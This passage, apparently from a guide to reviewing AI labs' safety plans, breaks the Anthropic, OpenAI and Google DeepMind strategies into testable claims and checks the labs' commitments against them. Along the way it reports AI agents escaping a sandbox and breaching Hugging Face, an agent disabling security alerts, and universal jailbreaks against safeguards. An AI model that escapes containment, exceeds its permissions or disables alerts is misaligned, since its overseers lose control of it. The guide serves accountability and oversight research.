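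Reviewers need more judgement to write down the steps a strategy leaves unstated. In *Anthropic*, a set of critical notes on the company's 2023 strategy essay, Matuschak objected that the essay did not discuss how Anthropic's actions would affect other labs, or why the company would resist the financial pressure to go faster. A reviewer working in 2023 could have filled the first gap with the inferred claim "Some other leading labs will adopt Anthropic's safety methods." The reviewer should choose the weakest claim that makes the argument work. "All other labs will adopt them" would be easier to refute, but Anthropic's argument works without it. In 2026 Anthropic described its hope for a "race to the top", in which companies copy one another's safeguards, so a reviewer can now replace the inference with Anthropic's own statement.

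The observation beside each claim should be one that the lab itself would accept as evidence against the claim. Some claims have no such observation because they only assert that something is possible. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030, and nothing that happens before then could show that this was never plausible. For a claim like this, the reviewer can instead write down what the plan must handle, which here means having safeguards ready if powerful AI arrives by 2030.

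### Anthropic's strategy

Anthropic first explained its strategy at length in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), six months before it published its first framework. It did not know how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, so it described three scenarios. In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are already largely enough. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, people cannot control a system much more capable than they are, so they should not build one.

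Anthropic responded by planning a portfolio of research that would be useful in all three scenarios. It included work on making AI safer and work on measuring how safe it is. If the work on safer AI kept failing, the measurements would help Anthropic convince the world to stop. The company also argued that this research needs frontier models, partly because some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability.

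Anthropic itself pointed out a difficulty for this strategy, which is that the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios might look the same until very powerful systems exist. A model that passes every test could be safe, or it could just be good at passing tests. Anthropic thought interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, offered the best chance of telling the difference, so a good deal of the portfolio depends on one difficult field.

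In later statements, Anthropic also argues that a lab which slows down alone merely falls behind less careful rivals. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic concluded that this could leave the world less safe than if no lab had stopped, partly because the lab that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. The *Public Benefit Report* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the outcomes at the end of the chain, which include solving the technical problems of AI safety and making safety a universal practice backed by law.

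| Claim | Basis | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI may soon exceed human ability, and nobody knows how to make such a system behave well reliably | Stated in 2023 | Progress stalls, or one training method keeps working under hard tests as models improve |
| 2. Good safety research needs frontier models | Stated in 2023 | Researchers solve the main problems on small models, and the solutions carry over to large ones |
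| 3. A portfolio of research will make AI safe if that is possible, and give warning if it is not | Stated in 2023 | Researchers still cannot tell a safe model from one that only behaves well in tests |
| 4. A developer that pauses alone may not lower total risk, and may raise it | Stated in 2026 | Other developers slow down when one does |
| 5. By staying at the frontier, Anthropic makes its rivals safer by more than it makes them faster | Inferred | Rivals quickly match its models' abilities but not its safeguards |
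| 6. Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely | Stated by its chief executive in 2026 | Anthropic reaches that conclusion and carries on |

Claim 5 is an inference because Anthropic has described the benefits of its example and the danger of racing, but the strategy also requires the benefits to outweigh the danger. Suppose, for illustration, that rival labs together pose a 6% risk of catastrophe and Anthropic's models add another 1%. If Anthropic stopped and its rivals carried on unchanged, the total would fall from 7% to 6%. Stopping would raise the total only if Anthropic's presence had been lowering its rivals' risk by more than one percentage point, for instance because they copied its safeguards. If its presence had been making them hurry, stopping would lower the total by more than one point.

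The argument for claim 4 also treats the other developers' behaviour as fixed. But each of them could make the same argument, counting Anthropic among the rivals that would carry on. Then no developer would pause, even if they all wanted everyone to pause. Anthropic's conditional promises about matching its competitors' safety measures partly address this.

Rivals' response to the delay in Anthropic's next training run may provide some evidence about claim 4. The delay is at least six weeks, which Mathur reports Amodei considers substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The claim will look weaker if rivals respond by delaying too, and stronger if they use the time to get ahead.

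Under the policy, reviewers can also look for this reasoning in Anthropic's risk report. If Anthropic decides that industry-wide risk is high and defends going ahead partly on the grounds of marginal risk, the report must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors. As Williams and Freund explain, the decision must then be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company.

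### OpenAI's strategy

OpenAI begins its 2025 post by explaining that it used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level ability, to arrive in one sudden leap. It therefore thought the safest course was to treat each existing system with more caution than its abilities seemed to deserve, which is why it at first withheld its model GPT-2. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one, so it releases its models step by step and studies how people use them.

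| Claim | Basis | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI improves gradually enough for lessons from one system to help with the next | Stated in 2025 | A new model has a dangerous ability or fault of which earlier models gave no sign |
| 2. Releasing models in stages makes AI safer, unless the risks become unacceptable | Stated in 2025 | Released models cause serious harm faster than OpenAI and society can adapt |
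| 3. Several layers of protection make a serious failure much less likely | Stated in 2025, and again in November 2026 | One fault or attack defeats several layers together |
| 4. Some safety methods will work better as models become more capable | Stated in 2025 as "not yet proven" | AI systems that check other AI systems miss more as both improve |
| 5. People can intervene in and switch off highly autonomous systems | Stated in 2025 as a requirement | Agents keep working after an order to stop, or escape containment |

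OpenAI qualified claim 1 by writing that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive, and that it is wary of assuming today's training methods will produce well-behaved models by default. One surprise in a new model would therefore not refute the claim, but a series of serious surprises would.

Claim 3 assumes that the layers tend to fail for different reasons, which OpenAI left unstated. If each of three layers misses one attack in ten, one in a thousand gets through when the misses are unrelated, but one in ten gets through when all three miss the same attacks. A reviewer would add this assumption to the claim as an inference, then look in the plan for tests of all the layers together. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it tests its protections both individually and end to end.

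The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is evidence about claim 5. According to KTVU, OpenAI found that its AI had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers. The 2025 post was most informative about learning from public use, so a reviewer who relied on it alone would miss the rules on sandboxes and internal use in OpenAI's November 2026 post.

### Google DeepMind's strategy

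Shah and colleagues list their assumptions about AI development and state what each one implies for their approach, which saves a reviewer much of the work. For example, they see no fundamental barrier that would stop AI at human level, so they plan to use AI systems to help supervise other AI systems instead of relying only on people. They also assume that powerful AI might arrive by 2030, so they focus on safeguards that developers can quickly add to their current training methods.

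| Claim | Basis | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Gradual increases in computing power and research effort will not cause large, sudden jumps in general ability | Stated in 2025 | A modest increase produces a system far beyond its predecessor |
| 2. Tests can show when a model has a dangerous ability, and safeguards can then keep it from people who would misuse it | Stated in 2025 | A model that passed the tests gives dangerous help, or attackers steal or unlock one that had safeguards |
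| 3. Developers can supervise models more capable than themselves by using AI to find flaws | Stated in 2025 as a research goal | Human judges with AI help still miss serious faults |
| 4. If a model turns out to be misaligned, monitoring and limited access will prevent severe harm | Stated in 2025 | In a trial, a model trained to cause harm gets past the controls, or AI monitors cover for it |
| 5. Safeguards against misuse reduce risk much only if all frontier developers use them | Stated in 2025 | Misuse falls substantially even though some developers lack safeguards |

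In Claim 1, Shah and colleagues rule out a large jump in AI capabilities without a comparable increase in computing power or research. They think progress could become very fast once AI systems take over much of the research, and they assume no limit on how much AI might improve in a year. Rapid progress alone would therefore not be evidence against the claim.

Google DeepMind's paper also lists what its approach leaves out. The company sets aside accidental mistakes by AI systems because it thinks severe harm from them is much less likely and ordinary safety engineering can reduce it. It also excludes structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, and leaves new dangers from superintelligence for future work. The reviewer should copy these exclusions below the claims. If Google DeepMind's plan contains nothing on structural risks, a consistency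 check should not count that as a gap, because the strategy excludes them. Whether a lab can safely leave them out is a question about adequacy.

For misuse, Shah and colleagues refer readers to the Frontier Safety Framework, which implements that part of the strategy. The framework's September 2025 version is newer and more authoritative than the paper, so it should take precedence where the two differ on misuse.

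A sudden jump in model ability would be a serious problem for Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which both expect to learn from each generation of models in time to prepare for the next. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that larger models can change in sudden and unpredictable ways, and gave this as a reason to study frontier models. A jump would partly support that argument, though it would also leave Anthropic less time to use what it learned. A reviewer who reduced all three labs' plans to one generic strategy, such as "test models and add safeguards", would miss this difference.

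### How the step goes wrong

The easiest mistake is to test the plan against a strategy that the reviewer would prefer. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) reproduces a statement that a coalition of scientists, lawyers and technology leaders signed on 18 November 2026. They wrote that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself, "yet races to build it first". The warning and the racing look inconsistent only to someone who believes that a company worried about a technology should not lead its development, and Anthropic's strategy is based on the opposite belief.

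The coalition could build a stronger case from Anthropic's own words. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that it must make every effort to avoid safety research speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology. Evidence that its models had pushed rivals to move faster would therefore count against the company by its own standard. The reviewer should record the source passage for each claim. A claim without one is either an inference, which should be labeled as such, or the reviewer's own opinion, which belongs elsewhere.

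Critics can disagree with a document's assumptions and still judge the rest of it as if those assumptions were true. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz strongly disagreed with several of OpenAI's key assumptions but thought OpenAI's document was strong if one accepted them. However, *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, reports difficulty separating disagreements with OpenAI's strategy from disagreements with how OpenAI communicates it.

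A reviewer can also go wrong by inferring a lab's strategy from its actions. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin that includes Anthropic's $500 billion in computing deals, its in-house chip team and its heavy spending on automating AI research. The inference that Anthropic's real strategy is to win a race may be right, but it is a theory about the company's motives. In a consistency check, the reviewer should record the items on the list as facts and compare them with the strategy as Anthropic published it.

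Essays by chief executives are hard to restate as testable claims because they mix several kinds of statement. Mathur reports that Amodei used his November essay to announce decisions Anthropic had already made, such as moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei also proposed laws that would let regulators block a company from training a model if the risk was unacceptable. Someone who treated the whole essay as company policy would wrongly report that Anthropic had agreed to give regulators this power.

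The essay also contains beliefs and conditional promises. KTVU quotes Amodei's view that pausing AI development is "infeasible and undesirable" and that AI can be built safely, and his promise that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Anthropic's official wording is weaker. Since April 2026, Anthropic has stated in its policy that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but it does not promise to do so. The reviewer should record whether each statement in an essay is a decision, a belief, a promise or a proposal, and whether any higher-ranking document also contains it.

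Two documents from the same lab may conflict. In 2023 Anthropic planned to promise that it would develop models beyond a certain level only if it could meet safety standards. Its current policy states that it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. The policy governs because it is newer and has more authority. The reviewer should record both passages with their dates, say which one governs and why, and note the lab's explanation, here the argument about pausing unilaterally. The reviewer will need the older passage to examine how the plan has changed.

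Sometimes it is unclear whether a newer document replaces an older one. In 2023 Anthropic also wrote that it should always act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it has sufficient evidence that it is not. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats this as a commitment. Anthropic now organises its policy by capability thresholds rather than scenarios, so it is hard to say whether the statement still applies. The reviewer should mark it "not clearly withdrawn" and ask Anthropic.

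Finally, a lab may have published a plan but no strategy. If Calder had released only its table of thresholds, tests and filters, a reviewer could guess a strategy from those items, but the plan would then almost certainly pass, because the strategy was derived from it. The right entry is "no strategy found", with the places searched, the date, and any reply from the lab. The reviewer can still check whether the items in the plan contradict one another and whether the lab has kept to them, but cannot report that the plan is consistent with the lab's strategy.

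## Matching commitments and milestones to the strategy

Once the strategy is a list of claims, the reviewer can set the plan beside it in a tracing table, which shows what supports each claim. The method comes from engineering, where aircraft software developers keep a table that links every requirement to the code that meets it and the test that confirms it. For example, if the landing gear must not fold while the aircraft is on the ground, the table would list the code that blocks a command to fold the gear and the test in which someone gives that command on the ground.

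Engineers read such a table in both directions. They trace forwards from each requirement to its code and tests to find unmet requirements, and backwards from the code to find code that nobody asked for, which may do something dangerous that nobody has tested. A reviewer of a safety plan likewise traces forwards from each claim to find gaps, and backwards from each commitment to find any that serves no stated claim.

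### Filling in the table

Calder's original plan produces this table:

| Claim | Commitment | Milestone | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests detect the dangerous ability | None | None | Novices attempt planning tasks before each release |
| The filter stops determined users | No release above the threshold without the filter | 1,000 hours of outside testing by 30 June | Outside testers look for a general way round the filter |
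| Nobody steals the weights | None | None | None |

The bottom row is a gap because every cell in it is empty. The two empty cells in the top row matter less, since the novice trials already support that row's claim.

Reviewers can easily match an item to a claim just because the two share a word. If Calder promised a yearly newsletter on computer security, for example, it would not belong in the bottom row, because it would not make the weights any harder to steal. To avoid this mistake, the reviewer can write one sentence for each link, explaining how the item would help make the claim true or reveal that it was false. If the reviewer can't write that sentence, the item does not belong in that row.

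Tracing backwards can also correct the list of claims. Suppose Calder promises to pay for a vaccine stockpile, which none of its three claims explains. When the reviewer asks why, Calder replies that some attackers will probably get round the filter, and it wants fewer people to die when they do. This is a good reason for the stockpile, but it means Calder does not believe its own claim that the filter stops determined users, so it should rewrite that claim.

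### Necessary, sufficient or helpful

The reviewer also labels each link. An item is necessary if the claim would fail without it, sufficient if it would be enough by itself, and helpful if it is neither but makes the claim more likely to be true. Calder's filter is necessary for the second claim because nothing else stands between the model and its users, but it is not sufficient because it might be weak. To label an evaluation, the reviewer considers what the lab would know without it. The novice trials are necessary because Calder has no other way to notice the dangerous ability.

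These labels matter because two rows with the same number of items can give very different amounts of support. Suppose a claim has three items beside it, and the lab has an 80% chance of completing each one, independently of the others. If all three are necessary and together sufficient, the claim has a 51% chance of holding. If each is sufficient on its own, the chance is above 99%. If all three are merely helpful, the claim could be false even if the lab completes every one.

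If a lab drops an item labeled necessary, the claim is unsupported, however many other items remain. Dropping an item labeled helpful only weakens the row.

The reviewer should take the label from the lab's own reasoning where possible. For example, OpenAI decided after the Hugging Face break-in that it should not rely on sandboxing alone, so by its own account sandboxing is not sufficient.

### Anthropic's Roadmap

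On 19 October 2026, Anthropic had five dated goals in its Roadmap. Tracing them backwards gives the following table.

| Area | Goal | Due | Claim it supports | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements | 1 July 2027 | Nobody steals or tampers with Anthropic's models | Helpful |
| Safeguards | Investigate attacks through its products with little or no human involvement | 1 January 2027 | People cannot use its models to cause a catastrophe | Helpful |
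| Cross-cutting | Keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for threats | 1 January 2027 | Anthropic would notice theft or sabotage, by people or by its own models | Necessary |
| Policy | Propose how governments can support embedded evaluators, independent assessors with standing access inside a lab | 15 December 2026 | Other developers become safer too | Helpful |
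| Policy | Propose ways for governments to target the pace of AI development, or explain why not | 15 January 2027 | Slowing down need not depend on one company acting alone | Helpful |
| Alignment | None | None | None | None |

Anthropic writes that security depends on "the strength of the weakest link", yet its security goal is to complete only most of its list of improvements. Meeting that goal would help, but an attacker could use whatever remains undone. Anthropic may well plan to leave the least important improvements until last, but a reader cannot assume so.

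The safeguards goal also covers only possible cyberattacks on some of Anthropic's products at first. The central records get the stronger label because a search for sabotage depends on having them. Anthropic could meet the January policy goal by publicly explaining why it had decided against a proposal, so meeting the goal would not necessarily support the claim. Amodei's November essay proposed laws on AI training, and the reviewer should watch whether Anthropic counts them towards this goal.

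The six claims drawn earlier from Anthropic's strategy concern research, rivals and pausing, so the security and safeguards goals do not fit any of them. But at the top of the Roadmap, Anthropic gives the purpose of these goals as preventing theft, sabotage and dangerous use of its models, so the reviewer can add this as a seventh claim before tracing forwards. The next table also draws on the commitments in Anthropic's policy.

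| Claim | Main support in the plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI may soon exceed human ability, and nobody knows how to make it behave well reliably | Regular risk reports on what models can do and how they behave | Supported |
| Good safety research needs frontier models | An analysis of the benefits of advancing the frontier, required only in some risk reports | Weak |
| Research will make AI safe if possible, and give warning if not | Alignment assessments, outside reviews and central records | Supported, without a dated alignment goal |
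| A developer that pauses alone may not lower total risk | Promises that depend on what competitors do, and the proposal on pace | Supported |
| Anthropic makes rivals safer by more than it makes them faster (inferred) | A public Roadmap for others to copy, and the proposal on evaluators | Half unsupported |
| Anthropic would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely | An explanation in each risk report of whether benefits justify risks | Weak |
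| Others cannot steal or misuse its models (added) | The security and safeguards goals, and existing protections | Supported |

The claim about frontier research is weak because Anthropic has to analyse the benefits of that research only in risk reports that rely partly on marginal risk. The risk reports are a natural place to address the claim about stopping, but Anthropic has not described any finding that would make it stop.

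The claim about rivals has two halves, one about making them safer and one about whether Anthropic's new models make them hurry. Anthropic's hope that other developers will take inspiration from its goals supports the first half. Nothing in the policy or the Roadmap would measure the second. The risk reports must include a comparison with competitors, but it describes a single moment, so it cannot show whether one developer caused another to speed up. Anthropic could fill this half of the row by promising to study, after each major release, whether rivals had brought their own launches forward. The reviewer inferred this claim, so the finding is weaker than it would be for a stated claim.

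### The missing alignment goal

Under Anthropic's policy, Roadmaps cover alignment as well as security, safeguards and policy. Until 19 October, the Roadmap did have a dated alignment goal, with a target of 1 October 2026. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of former Roadmap goals, preserves the full text. Its main parts were:

- to keep the public version of Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, in step with the version used in training;
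- to check a representative sample of training data and rewards against the constitution;
- to assess models' behaviour, using interpretability as well as behavioural tests;
- to test the company's alignment arguments thoroughly, probably by running the assessments on models deliberately trained to misbehave.

Anthropic reports that it kept the constitution up to date and that all its recent system cards include interpretability evidence. It also ran tests on deliberately misaligned models, "though not as extensively as we had intended". The check on training data found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so the company stopped running it routinely. Anthropic retired the goal while it considers which alignment goals are most effective, and it plans to publish more of its thinking. It kept one minimum commitment, to update the public constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained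 on a new version.

The labels help show how much is missing. Anthropic's strategy relies on research giving a warning if AI cannot be made safe. Assessments can provide that warning only if they would catch a model that hides its faults, and the most direct way to check this is to try them on models with known faults. These tests are therefore close to necessary, but Anthropic did less of this testing than it had planned. The check on training data was merely helpful. The remaining minimum, publishing the constitution promptly, lets outsiders see what behaviour Anthropic is aiming for, but a model could still depart from it.

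The alignment assessments continue and still support the claim, so this is not strictly a gap. But the plan has no milestone for judging progress on alignment. This matters because the strategy starts from the belief that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI behave well. The Roadmap also still lists goals that Anthropic expects to have mostly achieved by the time AI can automate research. That list includes consistent alignment audits and refers to "the goals listed above", but no current goal above it matches the audits.

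In Anthropic's defence, its policy does not promise a dated goal in every area at all times, and a badly chosen goal could draw effort away from better work. A fair entry in the table would be: "Assessments continue. Anthropic has had no dated alignment goal since 19 October 2026 and is reconsidering what the goal should be." If Anthropic publishes a new goal, the reviewer can replace the entry.

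### Anthropic's plan and its advice to the industry

Readers of Anthropic's policy can also compare what the company thinks the whole industry should do with what it plans to do itself. This comparison matters most at the threshold for automated research, which Anthropic announced in November that it had met. According to the policy, a developer that reaches this threshold should be able to make a strong argument on three subjects.

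| Subject of the argument | What the industry would probably need | Closest item in Anthropic's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers, including those backed by leading states | Security roughly at RAND SL4, and safeguards that well-resourced attackers cannot reliably defeat | Ambitious security research, and better internal red-teaming of its safeguards |
| Malicious insiders | Rules and controls on internal use that bind even the chief executive | Central records, which AI searches for concerning behaviour |
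| The models' own goals | Restrictions, monitoring, and strong evidence that the models are not inclined to deceive or sabotage | Alignment assessments and central records |

RAND SL4 appears only among the industry recommendations. Anthropic's own plan calls for research into "unprecedented levels of security", which might show how to reach SL4 or beyond. But a lab could complete this research without protecting its real systems any better, so the research helps achieve adequate security but doesn't guarantee it.

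According to the archive, by 30 September 2026 Anthropic had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, mostly to learn how much the restrictions would slow its staff. It had not focused on equally strong physical security. It had also begun putting some of the necessary controls into its working systems, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. A second prototype checks that an output came from a particular set of weights, which would help reveal whether an attacker had secretly altered a model.

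Anthropic has explained why it will not commit to the recommendations unilaterally, so the reviewer should record this difference as a stated shortfall rather than a gap in the plan, and include the company's explanation. Whether the shortfall leaves too much risk is a question of adequacy.

The wording also varies between thresholds. Anthropic writes that it expects to meet the industry standard at the thresholds for help with known chemical and biological weapons and for sabotage by misaligned models, though it cannot guarantee this. It states no such expectation for novel weapons or automated research. For automated research, it expects only to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk, which it could do even if no company met the standard.

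### OpenAI's layers and stages

OpenAI divides its protections into four layers: model alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block harmful actions, and monitoring. A reviewer would set these against OpenAI's three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) in a table, and check each of the twelve cells for a rule, a test, or a reason why OpenAI needs neither.

The alignment row draws mainly on OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, a December 2026 post. During training, the company counts signs of misalignment and uses the counts to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. Once staff start using a model, OpenAI studies how it misbehaves in real work. In one case, an agent disabled security alerts because a user had told it not to send messages on Slack. For public models, the system card reports fixed tests of whether a model gets around restrictions, misleads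 users or exceeds its permissions.

Some information on blocking comes from news reports. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each time a job needs output from a model, OpenAI's Control Room, the system that can halt research models, checks whether the job still has permission. If Control Room fails, it refuses every request. According to the system card for OpenAI's latest models, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI limits external access to the version with fewer cybersecurity refusals to a small, separately approved group. Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI's controls on internal use resemble those on public use.

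| Layer | Research | Internal deployment | External deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Test: signs of misalignment during training | Test: misbehaviour in real work | Test: fixed evaluations in the system card |
| Sandboxing | Rule: no live internet. Test: strong models try to escape | Loosened on purpose | Open |
| Blocking | Rule: no output without permission from Control Room | Practice: controls similar to those on public use | Rule: restricted access to the riskiest settings |
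| Monitoring | Practice: all frontier reinforcement learning runs. Test: replay of the July attack | Practice: all use with tools. Test: how well monitors can detect bad behaviour | Practice: most settings. Test: how well monitors can detect bad behaviour |

In the table, "practice" means something OpenAI says it does now but doesn't clearly promise to continue. Nine of the twelve cells contain a rule or a test, and a tenth contains only a practice. "Open" means the reviewer should look further, for instance in the documentation for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which runs on users' own computers. It is not a finding against the company.

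OpenAI loosened the sandbox for internal deployment because employees need models that can do practical work. The labels therefore change between columns. Good alignment is helpful during research but not necessary, because the sandbox should contain even a badly behaved model. It is much closer to necessary during internal deployment, so the evidence in that cell deserves the closest reading.

OpenAI's strategy of defence in depth assumes that the layers fail for different reasons. Full cells do not show this, so the reviewer needs tests in which one layer has already failed. The replay of the July attack on Hugging Face is one such test. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI ran its expanded monitoring on the recorded activity, and the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left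 their sandbox. In the original incident, the agents did not breach Hugging Face's systems until more than 30 hours later.

A replay is fairly weak evidence, because OpenAI had improved the monitoring with that attack in mind. A live incident in September is stronger evidence. A model reached the internet through a configuration error, monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also has AI agents try to provoke misaligned behaviour, then checks whether its other safeguards would detect and contain it.

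Safety cases belong mainly in the research column. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argued that structured safety documents should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks, continues. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment. OpenAI also called full safety cases "an aspirational north star". By November, Raj reports, every research job in which a model acts as an agent had to be linked to an approved safety case. A reviewer can count this requirement as a rule, but shouldn't assume that each approved document meets the standard OpenAI was still working towards in September.

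### Google DeepMind's thresholds

Google DeepMind's strategy paper deals separately with misuse, where a person uses a model to do harm, and misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions. The table matches both to the September 2025 version of the Frontier Safety Framework.

| Part of the strategy | Claim | Item in the framework | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Tests can show when a model has a dangerous ability | Capability levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, with earlier alert thresholds | Necessary |
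| Misuse | Safeguards can keep that ability from people who would misuse it | A response plan after a model reaches an alert threshold, and a safety case review before launch | Necessary |
| Misalignment | Developers can supervise models more capable than themselves by using AI to find flaws | None | None |
| Misalignment | Monitoring and limited access will prevent severe harm from a misaligned model | A capability level for automated AI research, and an exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control | Helpful |

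The misuse rows fit the strategy well. Google DeepMind uses a threshold to judge when a model has become dangerous, and the response plan covers what to do next. Neither is enough, because the tests might miss an ability and the safeguards might fail. Harmful manipulation in the framework traces back to misuse in the strategy, even though Google DeepMind published this version of the framework five months after the strategy paper. The level for automated research relates to both parts of the strategy, because a person could use a model with this ability to cause harm, or the model could pursue harmful aims of its own.

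Misalignment fits less well because the framework is built around what a model can do. A developer can use such a framework to decide when a model is capable enough to need monitoring, but not to determine whether people can supervise it, which depends on the quality of the supervision. The empty cell is therefore not yet enough to report a gap in Google DeepMind's plans. Shah and colleagues present supervision with AI help as a research goal and refer readers to the framework only for misuse. The reviewer should look elsewhere for research milestones or published tests of supervision, and report a gap only if that search finds nothing.

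According to the strategy, safeguards against misuse substantially reduce risk only if all frontier developers use them. A threshold for Google DeepMind's models cannot make other developers adopt safeguards. The company would have to support that part of the strategy through its policy work or agreements with other labs.

### Gaps and hidden items

An empty row may mean that the lab has no plan, that it has one it hasn't published, or that it has removed the relevant passage. The reviewer can usually narrow this down in four steps:

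1. Look for an explanation from the lab. Anthropic announced that it had retired its alignment goal, so the missing goal is not a redaction.
2. Search the lab's other documents. A risk report or system card may describe a safeguard that the framework omits.
3. Consider whether publishing the item would help an attacker or a competitor. The exact rules of a biology filter might help an attacker. The date by which a lab intends to test its alignment methods would not.
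4. Ask the lab, and record its answer or its failure to reply.

Secrecy is a good reason to leave out details but a poor reason to leave a row entirely empty, because a lab can nearly always reveal that an item exists without revealing how it works. For example, if Calder wrote, "By March, outside experts will have tried to steal our weights, and we will publish whether they succeeded," a thief would learn almost nothing useful.

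People who can see a lab's full plan can sometimes confirm whether it contains an unpublished goal. Anthropic shares its full Roadmap with all full-time employees, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, so many people could check. Its policy also requires outside reviewers of risk reports to state whether they generally agree with the reasons given for redactions.

OpenAI has signed agreements with four outside assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will test four claims about whether models could secretly work against their developers, including that training did not encourage such behaviour and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain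 how any removal affects its conclusions and disclose when OpenAI has declined to confirm something Apollo learned from employees. This would let readers tell whether Apollo could not support a claim or OpenAI had withheld the evidence for it.

If the question remains unsettled, the reviewer should write "not shown" in the row, with the places searched and the date. If reviewers treated a possible unpublished item as support, a lab could pass by publishing nothing. Marking the row as a gap would imply that the lab has no plan, when it may have kept one private.

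## Testing whether each commitment can be checked

Before relying on a commitment, the reviewer tests whether someone outside the lab could tell if the lab had kept it. Suppose Calder fills the empty row in its tracing table with a promise to take appropriate steps to protect its weights. Almost any step might count as appropriate, so nobody could show that Calder had broken the promise.

### Six questions about one commitment

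1. Who acts? The best answer is a named role or group, so that readers know whose decision it was.
2. What will they do? An observer should be able to recognise the action.
3. What triggers it? The lab should name the event or test result, and how it will decide whether that has happened.
4. By when?
5. What evidence will outsiders see?
6. What would count as failure?

Some commitments don't need an answer to every question. A standing rule, such as OpenAI's position that it should train frontier models with no live internet access, has no trigger or deadline. This rule is weak on evidence because outsiders can't inspect OpenAI's training systems, so they would normally learn of a breach only if OpenAI disclosed it. It is also weak on failure because it is unclear what would count as a breach. In September 2026 a configuration error let a model reach the internet. If that happened again,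 OpenAI could argue that it had followed the rule because it never meant to give the model access, and a critic could argue that the model still had access. OpenAI could settle this by adding a sentence on whether accidents count.

### Rewriting a vague sentence

In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI makes a promise about outside testing that starts "If we deem that a deployment warrants third party stress testing of safeguards". It adds a second condition, that high-quality testing is available, and then undertakes to "work with third parties to evaluate safeguards". A checkable version might read:

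> Before OpenAI releases a model that it treats as High or Critical, the Safety Advisory Group will appoint an outside organisation to spend at least 200 hours trying to defeat the model's safeguards. The system card will give the organisation's name, the hours it spent and its results. If the testers find a method that works on most test requests, OpenAI will not release the model until the testers have confirmed a fix. If no suitable organisation is available, the system card will list those that OpenAI asked.

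| Question | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group appoints the testers |
| What will they do? | "Work with third parties" | Spend at least 200 hours attacking the safeguards |
| What triggers it? | OpenAI's judgement that testing is warranted, and available testers | Any planned release of a High or Critical model |
| By when? | Not stated | Before release |
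| What will outsiders see? | Not stated here; elsewhere OpenAI promises information about safeguards, with possible redactions | Name, hours and results, or a list of those asked |
| What is failure? | Not stated | Releasing the model untested, or before the testers confirm a fix |

The 200 hours are only an example, and OpenAI would know better what figure makes sense. The failure condition matters most, as the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, shows. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, needed about ten hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many forbidden requests. With up to 200 tries at each request, the jailbreak succeeded on 78% of a set of cyber requests that OpenAI prohibits. A separate red-teaming campaign of 1,375 hours found another six complete universal jailbreaks. OpenAI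 promised to fix the problems the campaign found, but decided they were no reason to delay the launch, partly because it had other safeguards.

OpenAI worked with an outside tester, so it kept its original promise. The rewritten version would have required it to wait. Waiting may not have been the right choice, because defence in depth allows for one layer to fail. But a lab that relies on this argument could state in advance how many layers must fail before it delays a launch.

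### Two studies of many companies

Researchers have asked similar questions of many companies at once. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies promise, while Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored what companies have publicly shown they did.

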